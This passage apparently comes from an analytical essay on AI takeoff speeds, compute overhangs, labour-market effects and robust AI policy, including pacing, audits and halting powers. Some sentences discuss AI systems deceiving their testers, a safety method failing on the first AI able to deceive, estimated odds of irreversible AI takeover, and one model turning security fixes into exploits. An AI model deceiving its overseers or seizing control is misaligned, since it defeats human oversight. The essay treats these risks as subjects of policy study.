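The worked example depends on capability stalling while compute keeps growing, and this combination may be unlikely. The most likely causes of a slowdown around 2030 include shortages of money, electricity and advanced chips. These shortages would limit compute itself, leaving little or no overhang. An overhang builds up only if capability stalls for another reason, such as a lack of data or a training method that stops producing gains.

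Even then, investors might lose interest. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where something external stopped a technology, its main input kept improving, and rapid catch-up growth followed. It found no good example. The closest was the land speed record, which stood still during the Second World War and changed little until 1963. By then, private buyers could get jet engines developed for aircraft, and the record rose extremely fast for two years but didn't quite return to its old trend.

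AI Impacts studied pauses imposed from outside, and governments could create an overhang by ordering such a pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a country that starts six months behind a paused leader. At first the country would need 12 months to catch up, but after its compute had grown for two years, it would need less than six.

Several of AI Impacts' explanations for the missing overhangs apply equally well to a technical stall. New technologies depend on excitement about the future. When that fades, venture capital leaves quickly, while talented people leave more slowly and take longer to return. Demand for chips also falls. Jet engines kept improving without racing drivers, who buy hardly any of them, but AI companies are among the main customers for the chips they use. If they cut back, chipmakers have less reason to design better chips or build new factories. *Against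 “argument from overhang risk”* adds that research, infrastructure and recruitment would shrink together, and that rebuilding them could take nearly as long as building them would have taken without the interruption.

The best reply, made by several commenters on that essay, is that companies also need chips to run their existing models. Even if models stopped improving, demand for AI could keep growing for years while businesses worked out how to use it. The shortage of AI computing in early 2026 makes this argument fairly convincing. A stall might also free chips from training, since a company has little reason to pay for a larger training run that doesn't produce a better model.

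However, those chips would already be in use. A company that wanted them for a new method would have to take them from paying customers or outbid other users. It would do so if the method looked good enough, but perhaps only after smaller experiments had gone well, which would take time.

Epoch AI estimates that each dollar buys about 30% more computing power every year, which implies a gain of 2.2 times in three years and 3.7 times in five. One commenter's estimate that a billion dollars would buy 64 times as much compute after a three-year pause therefore seems far too high. At Epoch AI's rate, most of the 32-fold growth in the worked example would have to come from companies spending more, so the overhang depends heavily on investors' patience.

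### How long would the new method take to mature?

Byrnes, who makes the most radical case for a new paradigm, guesses in *Foom & Doom 1* that getting from a method that seems irrelevant to one that produces superintelligence will take at most about two years, and possibly no time at all. The research might take 0 to 30 person-years, compared with the millions that *AI 2027* envisages for language models.

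Byrnes expects a brain-like method to become useful late, which is part of why it could compress the timeline. Language models learn mainly by imitating human writing, which makes them useful early. A method that has to work things out for itself would look unimpressive until it could do something language models can't, and by then most of the hard research would be done. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which learned from scratch. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but getting it far beyond that takes very little. If researchers got stuck, they could also draw on some 100,000 existing papers about how the brain works, which Byrnes calls a "neuroscience overhang".

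Byrnes also guesses that training a human-level AI this way would take a couple of weeks and a single gaming graphics card instead of a data centre. If so, the overhang already exists, and a collapse in chip investment would limit how many copies people could run but wouldn't stop them from building the first one. The date would depend entirely on the discovery, which Byrnes thinks is probably 5 to 25 years away.

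These numbers rest on Byrnes's views about what the brain computes, which the essay doesn't defend in detail. In the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, one reader pointed out that several rivals to the transformer have matched it without clearly beating it, which suggests that most gains come from scale. Another replied that these rivals may all use the same overall approach and share its limits. A third saw no good reason to expect a much better paradigm within five or ten years if language models stalled, because neuroscientists have studied the brain for a long time without finding its central algorithm.

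The most concrete answer was that experiments would become cheaper. Training a model with about as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime, perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations, cost roughly $200,000 when Byrnes wrote, and the commenter expected it to cost about $30,000 five years later. Far more people would then be able to try unusual ideas at that scale. But the commenter thought such considerations alone justified a chance of no more than about 25% within ten years.

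Most new methods have needed more time than Byrnes allows. Much of the transformer's advantage appeared only as companies trained larger models, and researchers were still finding basic improvements in how to train it years after it was introduced in 2017. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that growth in compute, more than a steady flow of new ideas, may have driven most measured algorithmic progress.

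Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme version of this in which capability is the product of training compute, *T*, and the quality of the algorithms, *A*, but *A* helps only until it equals *T*. Capability therefore can't exceed *T*², and once it reaches that limit, better algorithms don't help until compute grows. This is the reverse of a compute overhang. Even a milder dependence on compute would matter. If the new method's advantage grew with the square root of compute, a method that was 300 times as efficient after the 32-fold build-out would have been only about 53 times as efficient without it.

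The new method might also need data or chips that are scarce or don't exist yet. To learn a job as people do, AI might need detailed records of people doing that job for months, and few such records may exist. The method might also run poorly on today's chips, which suit the arithmetic of today's neural networks. A company would then have to wait for somebody to design and manufacture a different kind.

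Existing AI is the main reason to expect a shorter wait. Even if it never improved after 2028, it could write the code for experiments, run them around the clock and look for better settings. The extra chips would also help, because researchers need compute to develop and check new algorithms (*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, 2025). Language models now look likely to help more than Byrnes expects. He thinks they will help only in the way that earlier programming tools did, but METR judges that AI was probably the main reason Anthropic's progress doubled. A new method might still take several years to mature, but probably fewer than the transformer did.

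The table below shows how much the result depends on these assumptions. Time runs from the discovery of the method, which covers 2.5 orders of magnitude of the gap at an even pace as it matures. Any remaining gap closes as effective compute grows threefold a year, as on the steady path. The 30% loss is GATE's figure for wear and obsolescence.

| Compute during the five-year stall | Time for the method to mature | Cognitive tasks AI can do after one year | Time to reach 100% |
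|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year | 1 year | About 100% | 1 year |
| Stays level | 1 year | 70% | About 4 years |
| Shrinks by 30% a year | 1 year | 54% | About 6 years |
| Doubles every year | 5 years | 36% | 5 years |
| Stays level | 5 years | 30% | About 8 years |

The calculation leaves out chips that companies add while the method matures. If compute kept doubling during that time, the passage would shrink from five years to about three and a half. Even so, a one-year takeoff requires both continued investment and a method that matures quickly. Without either, the passage takes about as long as on the steady path and ends in the early 2040s.

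Other technologies provide some support for the basic pattern. AI Impacts found that the capacity of optical cables levelled off and then rose rapidly back to its earlier trend. Most generations of cable had needed one important change in design, but the fourth needed three at once, so it came late and brought a larger improvement. Progress in particle accelerators also slowed as each design reached its limits and sped up when a new one arrived. In the worked example, AI likewise stalls and then rises rapidly, roughly back to the steady path's trend. But AI Impacts also found that jumps in technology more often follow accelerating progress than a pause.

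### How could anyone tell a stall from a pause in releases?

A company may release nothing for six months because it is testing a model for safety, waiting for a data centre or keeping its best system for its own researchers. Edelman noted in 2025 that a long time can pass between the start of a training run and a product's release, and that OpenAI was thought to have much larger clusters than any it had yet used to train a released model.

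Better evidence of a stall would come from what companies get for their compute:

- Several companies train models with much more compute than before, and the new models are hardly better than the old ones.
- Unreleased models are no better than public ones.
- Scores stop rising on new and difficult tests. A flat line on an old test may only mean that AI already gets nearly everything right, and Sarma and colleagues report that leading tests often reach this point within two years.
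- The length of the tasks that AI can complete alone stops growing.
- Companies move chips from training to serving customers, even though they have enough money for larger runs.

Any one of these could have another explanation, so several would have to appear together and last for perhaps a year. Outsiders can't see most of them without the kind of access Anthropic gave METR.

Spotting the end of a stall would be harder. Sarma and colleagues recommend monitoring that can detect sudden breaks, not just extend trends. A new method might look poor in small experiments, so an advantage that grows with size, as the transformer's did, would be a more useful sign than its score at any one size. If an obscure new method showed that pattern, there would be good reason to test it further and to worry about how many unused chips it could run on.

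There is very little evidence of a stall in late 2026. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled included unreleased models. AI's failures at ordinary office work and slower revenue growth at AI companies could be signs of a general stall, but they could also mean that AI is improving faster at well-defined tasks than at whole jobs.

People have also announced stalls too early. One commenter on *Against "argument from overhang risk"* thought it more than 90% likely that the current approach was already reaching a plateau. Byrnes offers a more concrete test of whether current methods fall short, asking if AI can found a company and grow it to $1 billion in yearly revenue without human help. If AI kept failing at such long projects despite much larger training runs, the case for a stall would be considerably stronger.

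## What does the speed of takeoff change for society?

On the steady path, AI might take about eight years to go from doing a fifth of cognitive tasks to doing all of them. It might take only one year if there is a software intelligence explosion, or if progress stalls and then someone finds a much better method. The AI at the end could be equally capable in either case, but a faster takeoff would give people much less time to notice problems, fix them and adjust.

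### How much warning would people get?

A short transition may involve as many generations of models as a long one, but people would have far less time to react to each. If each generation gains half an order of magnitude of effective compute, crossing a gap of four orders of magnitude takes eight generations at either speed. The table compares a transition that runs from the start of 2027 to the end of 2034 with one that begins and ends in 2027.

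| | Eight years | One year |
|---|---|---|
| Time between generations | 1 year | About 6 weeks |
| US congressional elections | 4 | None |
| Chance of at least one serious accident, if they happen every two years on average | 98% | 39% |

If accidents depend more on how many new models companies release than on how much time passes, the short transition could have as many accidents as a longer one. But they would come much closer together, and investigators might still be working out what went wrong with one model after its developer had replaced it twice. A sudden jump from a new method would give even less warning.

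### Would there be time to repair faults?

Some faults appear only when people start using a system. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the debate about AI's pace, mentions a tool from the company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. Those doctors could still rely on their own judgement, so a similar fault would be much more dangerous in an AI that ran the whole hospital.

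In a slow takeoff, engineers can find and repair such faults while AI still has limited responsibilities. If a repair takes six months, AI learns to do another 5% of cognitive tasks in that time during an eight-year transition, and another 40% during a one-year transition. In the one-year transition, the repair might no longer suit the system by the time it is ready.

AI could also speed up the repairs. If automated researchers worked ten times as fast as people, they could do six months of safety research in less than three weeks. But people would have to trust the AI doing that research, and tests that involve real patients or customers would take as long as before.

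*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that a century of technological progress in a few years would force people to make one hard-to-reverse decision after another, on matters such as new weapons and the rights of digital beings. It adds that people couldn't leave all of these decisions to wiser future AI, because some would come up before that AI existed.

Practice on weaker systems has limits, because a safety method might work on every AI that is too weak to deceive its testers and then fail on the first one that can. However, a slow takeoff would probably include a period when AIs deceived people clumsily, and engineers could learn a lot from catching them.

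### What is a lead worth?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the best AI models that anyone can download with the best closed models, which companies keep on their own computers. On 3 December, the leading open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. A closed model had first reached the same score 93 days earlier. Epoch AI finds a similar gap on its own index, averaging four months since January.

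A three-month lead is about 3% of an eight-year transition and 25% of a one-year transition. The table shows what this means if AI crosses a gap of four orders of magnitude at an even pace.

| | Eight years | One year |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the transition that a three-month lead covers | 3% | 25% |
| Leader's advantage in effective compute | 1.3 times | 10 times |
| Cognitive tasks the follower's AI can do when the leader's can do all of them | 97.5% | 80% |

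The leading companies are usually less than three months apart. But if progress accelerated during the transition, a lead of the same length would be a bigger advantage near the end than at the start.

A lead in AI could also become a lead in other technologies. Cotra thinks the first country to develop AGI could probably impose its will on all the others if a six-month lead in AI put it centuries ahead in weapons. This scenario is much more plausible in a fast takeoff.

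One company or country might come to dominate even in a slow takeoff. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) started from Christiano's view that AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. He argued that a country 30 years ahead of everyone else during the industrial era could have conquered the world. The best warships of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. At 10 to 100 times that pace, a lead of about four months to three years might be enough.

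Kokotajlo originally thought the leading company could extend its lead by keeping its discoveries secret while using everyone else's. He later found a serious mistake in this argument, which he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* ("DSA" stands for decisive strategic advantage, the ability to take over the world). He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a company has 100 secret ideas that its rival would need a year to find. If everyone's research becomes ten times faster, the rival needs only about five weeks. To stay a year ahead, the company would need 1,000 secret ideas.

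Faster progress means a company needs a smaller lead, but it also tends to shrink the lead the company has. Kokotajlo still thought a single company could probably gain a decisive advantage if it did about 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. It wouldn't have to defeat a government in a war if it could gain control of one through AI-assisted lobbying. A slow takeoff therefore makes domination less likely mainly if many organisations share the research.

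### Would job losses come gradually or all at once?

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the American job market until 2030 for the Anthropic Institute. It separates workers in cognitive occupations, such as managers, professionals, and sales and office staff, from everyone else. When AI takes over cognitive work, some of the people who did it have to find other kinds of job. The table shows the results for 2030 in three scenarios, but the paper doesn't assign probabilities to them.

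| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive work that AI could do | 32% | 48% | 80% |
| Change in cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

The substantial scenario is close to the steady path, on which AI can do about 49% of cognitive tasks at the start of 2030. More people than usual lose their jobs in the substantial scenario, but most soon find new ones. In the extreme scenario, AI's abilities are less than twice as broad, but more than five times as many cognitive jobs disappear, partly because businesses use AI more widely and let it replace workers more often.

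Losing a job is also worse when many other people lose theirs at the same time. In the model, a cognitive worker's search for other kinds of work is normally only 17% as effective as a search within cognitive occupations. Korinek and colleagues reduce this to 4% in the extreme scenario, partly because so many people would be looking at once for jobs that employers hadn't yet created. They chose the 4% figure by judgement, since AI hasn't yet displaced enough people to measure it.

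A rough calculation shows how much the length of the transition might matter. In the 2010s, about 0.84% of employed cognitive workers became unemployed each month, or around 10% a year. Suppose AI goes from doing 20% of cognitive tasks to doing all of them, and employers cut jobs in proportion. If this took eight years, it would roughly double the normal number of cognitive workers becoming unemployed each month. If it took one year, the number would be about nine times the normal level, and half of all American jobs would disappear. This is close to a worst case, because many people would move to tasks that AI couldn't yet do and many employers would be slow to adopt it.

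The model can't properly simulate a one-year transition because it leaves out robots, the fall in spending when many people lose their incomes, and some of the ways AI speeds up its own development. In the extreme scenario, the economy would gain enough to compensate cognitive workers in full, but this would require transferring about 9% of GDP, roughly the cost of Social Security and Medicare combined. Governments have never redistributed so much in response to a new technology, and a fast takeoff would give them very little time to start.

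*The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, describes three camps. The "alarmed" expect AI to replace a large share of white-collar labour within about a decade. The "patient" expect the change to take several decades, because AI is unreliable and organisations are slow to reorganise. Factories, for example, took more than 40 years to make full use of electricity. The "excited" expect AI to create more work for people than it removes.

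Speed affects which camp is right. Korinek and colleagues cite research finding that new kinds of work in the United States appeared roughly as fast as automation removed old ones from 1947 to 1987, but only about half as fast from 1987 to 2017. If people need years to invent new jobs and learn to do them, the excited camp's forecast is much more plausible for a slow takeoff than for a fast one. Tawil also points out that different camps could be right at different times. Slow adoption might support the patient view for years, until a breakthrough suddenly made the alarmed or the excited view come true. A stall followed by a new paradigm could produce this sequence.

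### Could slow adoption set the pace?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton and leading members of the patient camp, argue that AI is a "normal technology", like electricity or the internet. They expect it to take decades to transform society. As *Lab vs. Life* explains, they divide progress into four stages: inventing methods, building products, getting people to use them, and changing organisations and laws to suit them. Developers need feedback from the later stages to improve their methods, so slow adoption also slows progress in the laboratory.

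*Lab vs. Life* compares two AI systems. AlphaZero became better at chess than any person after three hours of playing against itself. Waymo's self-driving cars took about 20 years to develop, because engineers had to learn from trials on real roads. If most jobs are more like driving than chess, even very capable AI might spread slowly.

In *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026), Narayanan writes that the normal-technology view holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself. Narayanan takes this possibility seriously but argues that no laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work.

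There is a strong argument that employment would change more slowly than AI capabilities. A hospital, for example, can't hand its work over to AI the day after a company trains a better model. But more capable AI might speed up adoption by learning to fit into existing workplaces, so that employers wouldn't have to reorganise around it. New companies with few human employees could also take customers from firms that adapted slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep supervising AI, partly because poorly controlled systems would make costly mistakes. Whether they keep doing so depends on companies' choices as well as the technology's capabilities.

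The argument that slow adoption would protect society is weaker for the balance of power. An AI company can use its latest model for its own research before hospitals or banks adopt it. If this gave the company a large enough advantage, slow adoption elsewhere wouldn't protect anyone.

### What if the fastest progress is out of sight?

AI could advance rapidly inside a few companies while the rest of the economy barely changed. Employment figures might look normal throughout a software intelligence explosion, and outsiders would judge AI mainly by the models companies released.

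Those models could be badly out of date. Raschka compares only public models and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. Suppose a company uses each new model internally for six months before releasing it. When its internal AI can do every cognitive task, its public AI can do 95% of them if the transition takes eight years, but only 60% if it takes one year.

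In Kokotajlo's 2019 scenario, the leading companies "go quiet" early in the takeoff and rely on money from investors or governments. In 2026 the leading companies still released new models frequently, and selling access to those models paid for much of their growth. But if automated researchers became productive enough, a company might gain more by running them on the chips that now serve its customers. Outsiders might then think AI progress had stalled when it was speeding up.

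### Is a slow takeoff safer?

A slow takeoff gives people more time to prepare, but it also gives more people access to dangerous AI. In an eight-year transition, anyone could download a model nearly as capable as the best closed ones and use it for years before the transition ended. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reported that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks after the fixes became public but before users received them. Defenders can use the same AI to find weaknesses first, and a slow takeoff gives them longer to do so. Whether wider access makes the world more dangerous depends partly on how quickly people install the fixes.

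People could also lose control without a sudden takeover. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and governments depend on people, which is part of why they serve them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, companies and governments have less reason to care what people want. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states funded mainly by oil, which can often be less responsive to their citizens.

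The obvious remedies can create new problems. If a government taxes AI companies and gives the money to people who have lost their jobs, those people come to depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes. Their loss of influence could be hard to notice if the economy is growing quickly and public services are improving. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, GDP is a third higher than without AI, but the share of income that goes to workers falls from 60% to 45% by 2030.

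Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that such accounts leave out resistance. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he argues that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that limits it. People form movements, fight over new technologies and change their minds. They also react to what they expect. A rumour that a bank is about to fail can make it fail, and the expectation of very powerful AI could similarly cause a political crisis before that AI exists.

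This is a good reason to doubt that people would gradually lose power without resisting, but it doesn't show that their resistance would succeed. Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies and countries that refuse to hand work over to AI may lose to those that do, and that governments could use AI to prevent protests. Timing probably matters a great deal, because strikes and protests have more force while employers and governments still need people.

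A fast takeoff wouldn't avoid this problem. If people remained in control afterward, AI would still be able to do all their work, and the same pressures would begin then. A slow takeoff starts those pressures earlier, but it also gives people a chance to respond while they still have bargaining power.

People might not use the chance to respond that a slow takeoff gives them. When change comes in small steps, they can get used to each one, and no single step seems serious enough to act on. They may also fail to notice how far AI has come. When Korinek and colleagues surveyed nearly 11,000 American adults in August 2026, 19% said AI would never be able to write routine business emails and documents as well as a skilled professional.

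## Which policies hold up on every path?

Governments and companies have to choose policies before they know which path AI will take: steady scaling, acceleration through automated research, or a stall that ends with a new method. A policy that works on one path may do nothing or make things worse on another. A robust policy gives acceptable results on all three, even if it isn't the best on any.

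Sarma and colleagues compare the problem to military planning. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is.

### Comparing policies by regret

Regret is how much worse a policy turns out than the best policy for the path that actually occurs. It offers a way to compare policies without first agreeing on probabilities. Suppose a government has three options:

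- Wait: do nothing until AI visibly changes the economy.
- Prepare: hire experts, inspect AI companies and get the legal power to stop a training run, but use that power only if AI passes a danger threshold.
- Pause now: stop companies from training more capable models immediately.

The table uses invented numbers, from 0 to 100, for the total harm on each path, counting both accidents and missed benefits. Each cell gives the regret and the subtraction that produces it.

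| Policy | Steady scaling | Automated research | Stall, then new method | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 (10 − 10) | 50 (90 − 40) | 30 (60 − 30) | 50 |
| Prepare | 5 (15 − 10) | 10 (50 − 40) | 0 (30 − 30) | 10 |
| Pause now | 30 (40 − 10) | 0 (40 − 40) | 35 (65 − 30) | 35 |

A government that wants to minimize its largest possible regret would prepare, but one willing to assign probabilities to the paths might pause now instead. Pausing now has the lowest average regret if the automated-research path is more than 75% likely and the first and third paths are equally likely.

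Preparation works only if the government notices the danger in time. Suppose the threshold fails half the time on the automated-research path, and failure is as bad as waiting. The regret from preparing then rises from 10 to 30 on that path, and pausing now becomes the better choice once the path is 50% likely, instead of 75%. Two people who agree on the forecast could therefore disagree about a pause if one doubts that the government would react.

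Mowshowitz applies a similar test without numbers, that a plan should hold up whether or not the decisive events come in 2027. Many proposals do badly on tests like this. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Marsh found that some look great until one traces their effects through a scenario, and ended up with only two recommendations.

Several writers favour some form of preparation. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) recommend that governments avoid heavy regulation for now while they build the ability to regulate competently later. IFP, an American think tank, recommends measures that target only serious and irreversible harms, barely slow the use of existing AI, and are worth having even if automated research never becomes dangerous. It also wants these measures to avoid penalising cautious companies and countries, or creating a regulator that somebody is likely to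 misuse.

One of IFP's 23 measures is a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. That is about one eight-thousandth of what the biggest cloud companies planned to invest in 2026, so the loss would be small if the money proved unnecessary.

### What should set off stricter rules?

Many proposals regulate AI by the compute used to train it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests risk assessments, approval in advance and reports on how companies use their data centres, with an international agency to monitor national regulators. Regulators can measure compute fairly easily. On the steady path, the most capable systems also tend to need the most compute, so a compute threshold roughly identifies them.

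A compute threshold weakens as algorithms improve. Suppose a law covers training runs above 10²⁶ operations. If algorithms become 1.7 to 2.5 times as efficient each year, then after five years a company could train an equally capable model with 14 to 98 times less compute, and the law wouldn't cover it. A regulator could lower the threshold every year, but a new method could make the lower threshold useless at once. If the method were 300 times as efficient, a company could train the same model with about 3 × 10²³ operations, which cost only around $200,000 in 2025. On the automated-research path, the leading companies would already be above any sensible threshold, but a regulator couldn't use it to measure how fast they were improving.

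Rules could instead apply to particular companies. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) has proposed regulating the developers of the most advanced systems, and counts five to ten of them in the United States. This would cover a new method if one of those companies found or copied it, but not if a start-up found it and kept it secret.

A rule can also depend on what AI can do, regardless of how it was built, as with Anthropic's threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress. This threshold imposes little burden on the steady path, where AI might not cross it for years, and it measures the speedup that drives the automated-research path. It could miss a new paradigm, though, because people might make the discovery without much help from AI. Tests for specific dangerous abilities, such as designing pathogens, would cover that case better.

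A capability threshold is useful only if somebody measures in time whether a model has reached it. METR's team needed 11 weeks to study Anthropic's progress. If effective compute grew by four orders of magnitude at a constant rate over eight years, it would grow about 1.3-fold in 11 weeks. If the same increase took one year, it would grow sevenfold in 11 weeks, and the results would describe a model several generations old.

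Sarma and colleagues also warn against relying on tripwires that trigger policies automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests that were supposed to stay difficult for years, but no single milestone has changed policy dramatically. People struggle to define thresholds in advance and then argue about whether AI has crossed them. Sarma and colleagues instead suggest using milestones to prompt a reassessment, for example when AI can complete software projects that last several weeks or automates more than half of AI research.

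Continuous reporting would shorten the delay. IFP wants companies to publish how far they have automated their research, and wants Congress to require incident reports and protect whistleblowers. Reporting is probably the most robust measure. On the steady path, it would show that nothing drastic was happening. On the automated-research path, it might be the only early warning, since the fastest progress could happen inside companies. During a stall, it would help outsiders distinguish a real plateau from a pause in releases.

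The main drawback is that detailed reports can help competitors, which is why Anthropic redacted so much of METR's. Confidential reports to a government would reduce this problem, but then the public would have to trust the government's reading of them.

### Auditors, stolen models and emergency powers

Reports are more useful if someone can check them. In September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising safety controls and audits. The White House has since told developers to hire external auditors by 31 December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

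Auditors already inside a company can be useful on any path, because they don't need to know in advance how progress will happen. But the accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, concludes from an economic model that the accord won't slow the race, because each company gains as much as before from speeding up. It could still make development safer at a given speed.

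Protecting model weights from theft is also valuable on every path. Whoever steals them gets the model without paying to develop it, and can remove its safeguards. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing weights. Good security takes a long time to build, so companies should start before they have a model worth stealing.

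Securing model weights would protect less after a stall. If a new method made existing chips hundreds of times as productive, a thief might need only a description of the method, which could fit in an email. Companies would have to guard their research ideas as well as their models, which is harder because researchers take ideas with them when they change jobs.

Emergency powers to halt training matter most when progress is fast or surprising. Three bills before Congress would let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require a licence before release, while the FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Hashim and colleagues consider the third bill, the draft SAFE AI Act, the strongest. It would place government evaluators inside companies and let them test models before even internal use.

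The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI require limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on the resources used to develop them, and set minimum levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. None of the other bills deals directly with the feedback loop.

A halting power imposes little burden while nobody uses it, but a government could abuse it to punish a company it disliked or favour another. It also can't stop a project the government doesn't know about. Companies may also try to weaken such powers. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that a draft bill Anthropic circulated to lawmakers could make it legally harder than it is today to stop the release of a dangerous model.

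### Would the measures arrive in time?

Under the SAFE AI Act, the government would get emergency halting powers almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, those measures would begin in September 2028.

A whole takeoff might also last eighteen months. In a worked example, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* assumes that at full speed, AI would take 1.5 years to go from automating all coding to beating top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The table compares three delays with takeoffs of different lengths, assuming each delay begins when the takeoff does.

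| Measure | Delay | Share of a one-year takeoff | Share of an 18-month takeoff | Share of an eight-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A study like METR's | 11 weeks | 21% | 14% | 3% |
| Hiring auditors under the accord | 3 months | 25% | 17% | 3% |
| Most of the SAFE AI Act, once law | 18 months | 150% | 100% | 19% |

Starting rules a few months earlier or later could greatly change how much danger they cover. In Gan's model of the 18-month takeoff, AI makes half its progress in the first 15 months and the other half in the last three, which also carry three-quarters of the danger. Rules that began after 12 months would cover most of the danger, but a further six-month delay would leave them covering none of it. Gan assumed these proportions, but any takeoff that speeds up will have a similar pattern.

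The obvious remedy is to pass laws before the takeoff starts and give regulators the staff to apply them early. If progress turned out to be slow, regulators could use the extra years to correct badly written rules.

### Support that grows as people lose jobs

Policies for workers can respond to what happens in the economy, because job losses are easier to observe than AI's hidden abilities. Tawil recommends collecting better data on how businesses use AI and testing wage insurance and short training courses. Tawil calls these measures deliberately modest because they make sense under every forecast. Researchers would also identify in advance the thresholds for stronger action.

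Wage insurance pays part of the difference when someone who has lost a job takes another at lower pay. If it covers half the difference, a person whose salary falls from $60,000 to $45,000 receives $7,500 a year. It suits the steady path, where most people can find other work. It pays nothing to someone who can't find a job, so it would not be enough on its own if a sudden shift left many people unable to find work.

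Income support that holds up on every path would have to expand automatically as unemployment rises. A law could, for example, extend unemployment benefits when joblessness among office workers passed 6%, and begin payments to all adults if it passed 12%. On the steady path, the payments to all adults might never start. But Sarma and colleagues point out that the administrative systems and the money take years to arrange, so a government can't wait until layoffs begin to prepare them.

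### What would pacing AI involve?

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to "pace" automated AI development. Pacing means deliberately controlling how soon AI reaches a given level, and a pause is the extreme form. The AI Futures Project's four proposals for the United States range from simple to ambitious:

- **Pause:** Companies temporarily stop improving their best models, for example by using all their compute to serve customers.
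- **Compute shares:** Companies use at least 70% of their compute for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making AI more capable.
- **Older research assistants:** Companies may use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier.
- **Risk limit:** Independent assessors estimate the danger at each company, and the government sets a maximum.

Under the second proposal, companies would have to publish their safety research. Otherwise they could disguise work on capabilities as safety research, and regulators would struggle to tell the difference. Publishing would remove most of the incentive to do this, because competitors would get the results for free.

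The nine-month rule should appeal to anyone unsure about takeoff, because it slows companies a lot only if the feedback loop is strong. If AI contributes little to AI research, making companies use an older assistant hardly slows them, so people who expect steady progress would, by their own forecast, lose little by accepting the rule. It wouldn't do much about a new method that people discovered themselves.

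The risk limit is the most direct policy, but nobody knows how to measure the risk reliably. The AI Futures Project supposes that a full-speed takeoff has a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible AI takeover, and that this regime could lower it to around 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China. The group says it is highly uncertain about both figures. It suggests a limit of roughly 1% per company per month.

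A monthly limit on risk doesn't cap the total risk. If three companies each ran an independent 1% risk every month, the total would reach about 42% after 18 months and 60% after 30. To keep the total from rising as development took longer, regulators would have to lower the monthly limit.

The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing would be good once AI can automate all coding. Some of its members favour starting sooner and others expect little benefit from that, but all support trying moderate versions now. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano goes further and wants developers to pause until AI safety and security are much better.

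### Can one company or country slow down alone?

Gan's model of competition suggests that a company gains little by slowing down on its own. In the model, three racing companies finish the takeoff in 18 months. If a rule required all three to devote the same share of compute to research, chosen for their joint benefit, the takeoff would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 4%. If only one company adopts that share, its rivals slow down only partly, because they still want to win.

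In this model, more safety spending is a poor substitute for limits on racing. If every company had to spend 25% of its compute on safety but could still race, the chance of catastrophe would be about 54%. The model starts from the AI Futures Project's estimate of 75%, so the size of the benefit is no more certain than that estimate.

A 69-month takeoff could also give foreign competitors time to catch up. The AI Futures Project estimates that China is four to eight months behind the United States, but would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much of its progress comes from copying them. A 51-month slowdown would last several times longer than that. The United States could slow down on its own for about a year, but anything much longer would need an international agreement.

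A policy can hold up on every path of AI progress and still fail because of how another country responds. In Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock*, the nine-month rule and the risk limit lower the danger from American AI but raise the danger to the world if a rival keeps racing. Both cause most of their delay late in the takeoff, when the rival can catch up at a high level of capability. Fixed compute shares spread the delay more evenly.

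### How growing compute changes a slowdown

A fixed limit on the share of compute that goes to research becomes less effective every month because the supply of chips keeps growing. If compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, halving that share delays the end of the takeoff only from 18 months to about 22.

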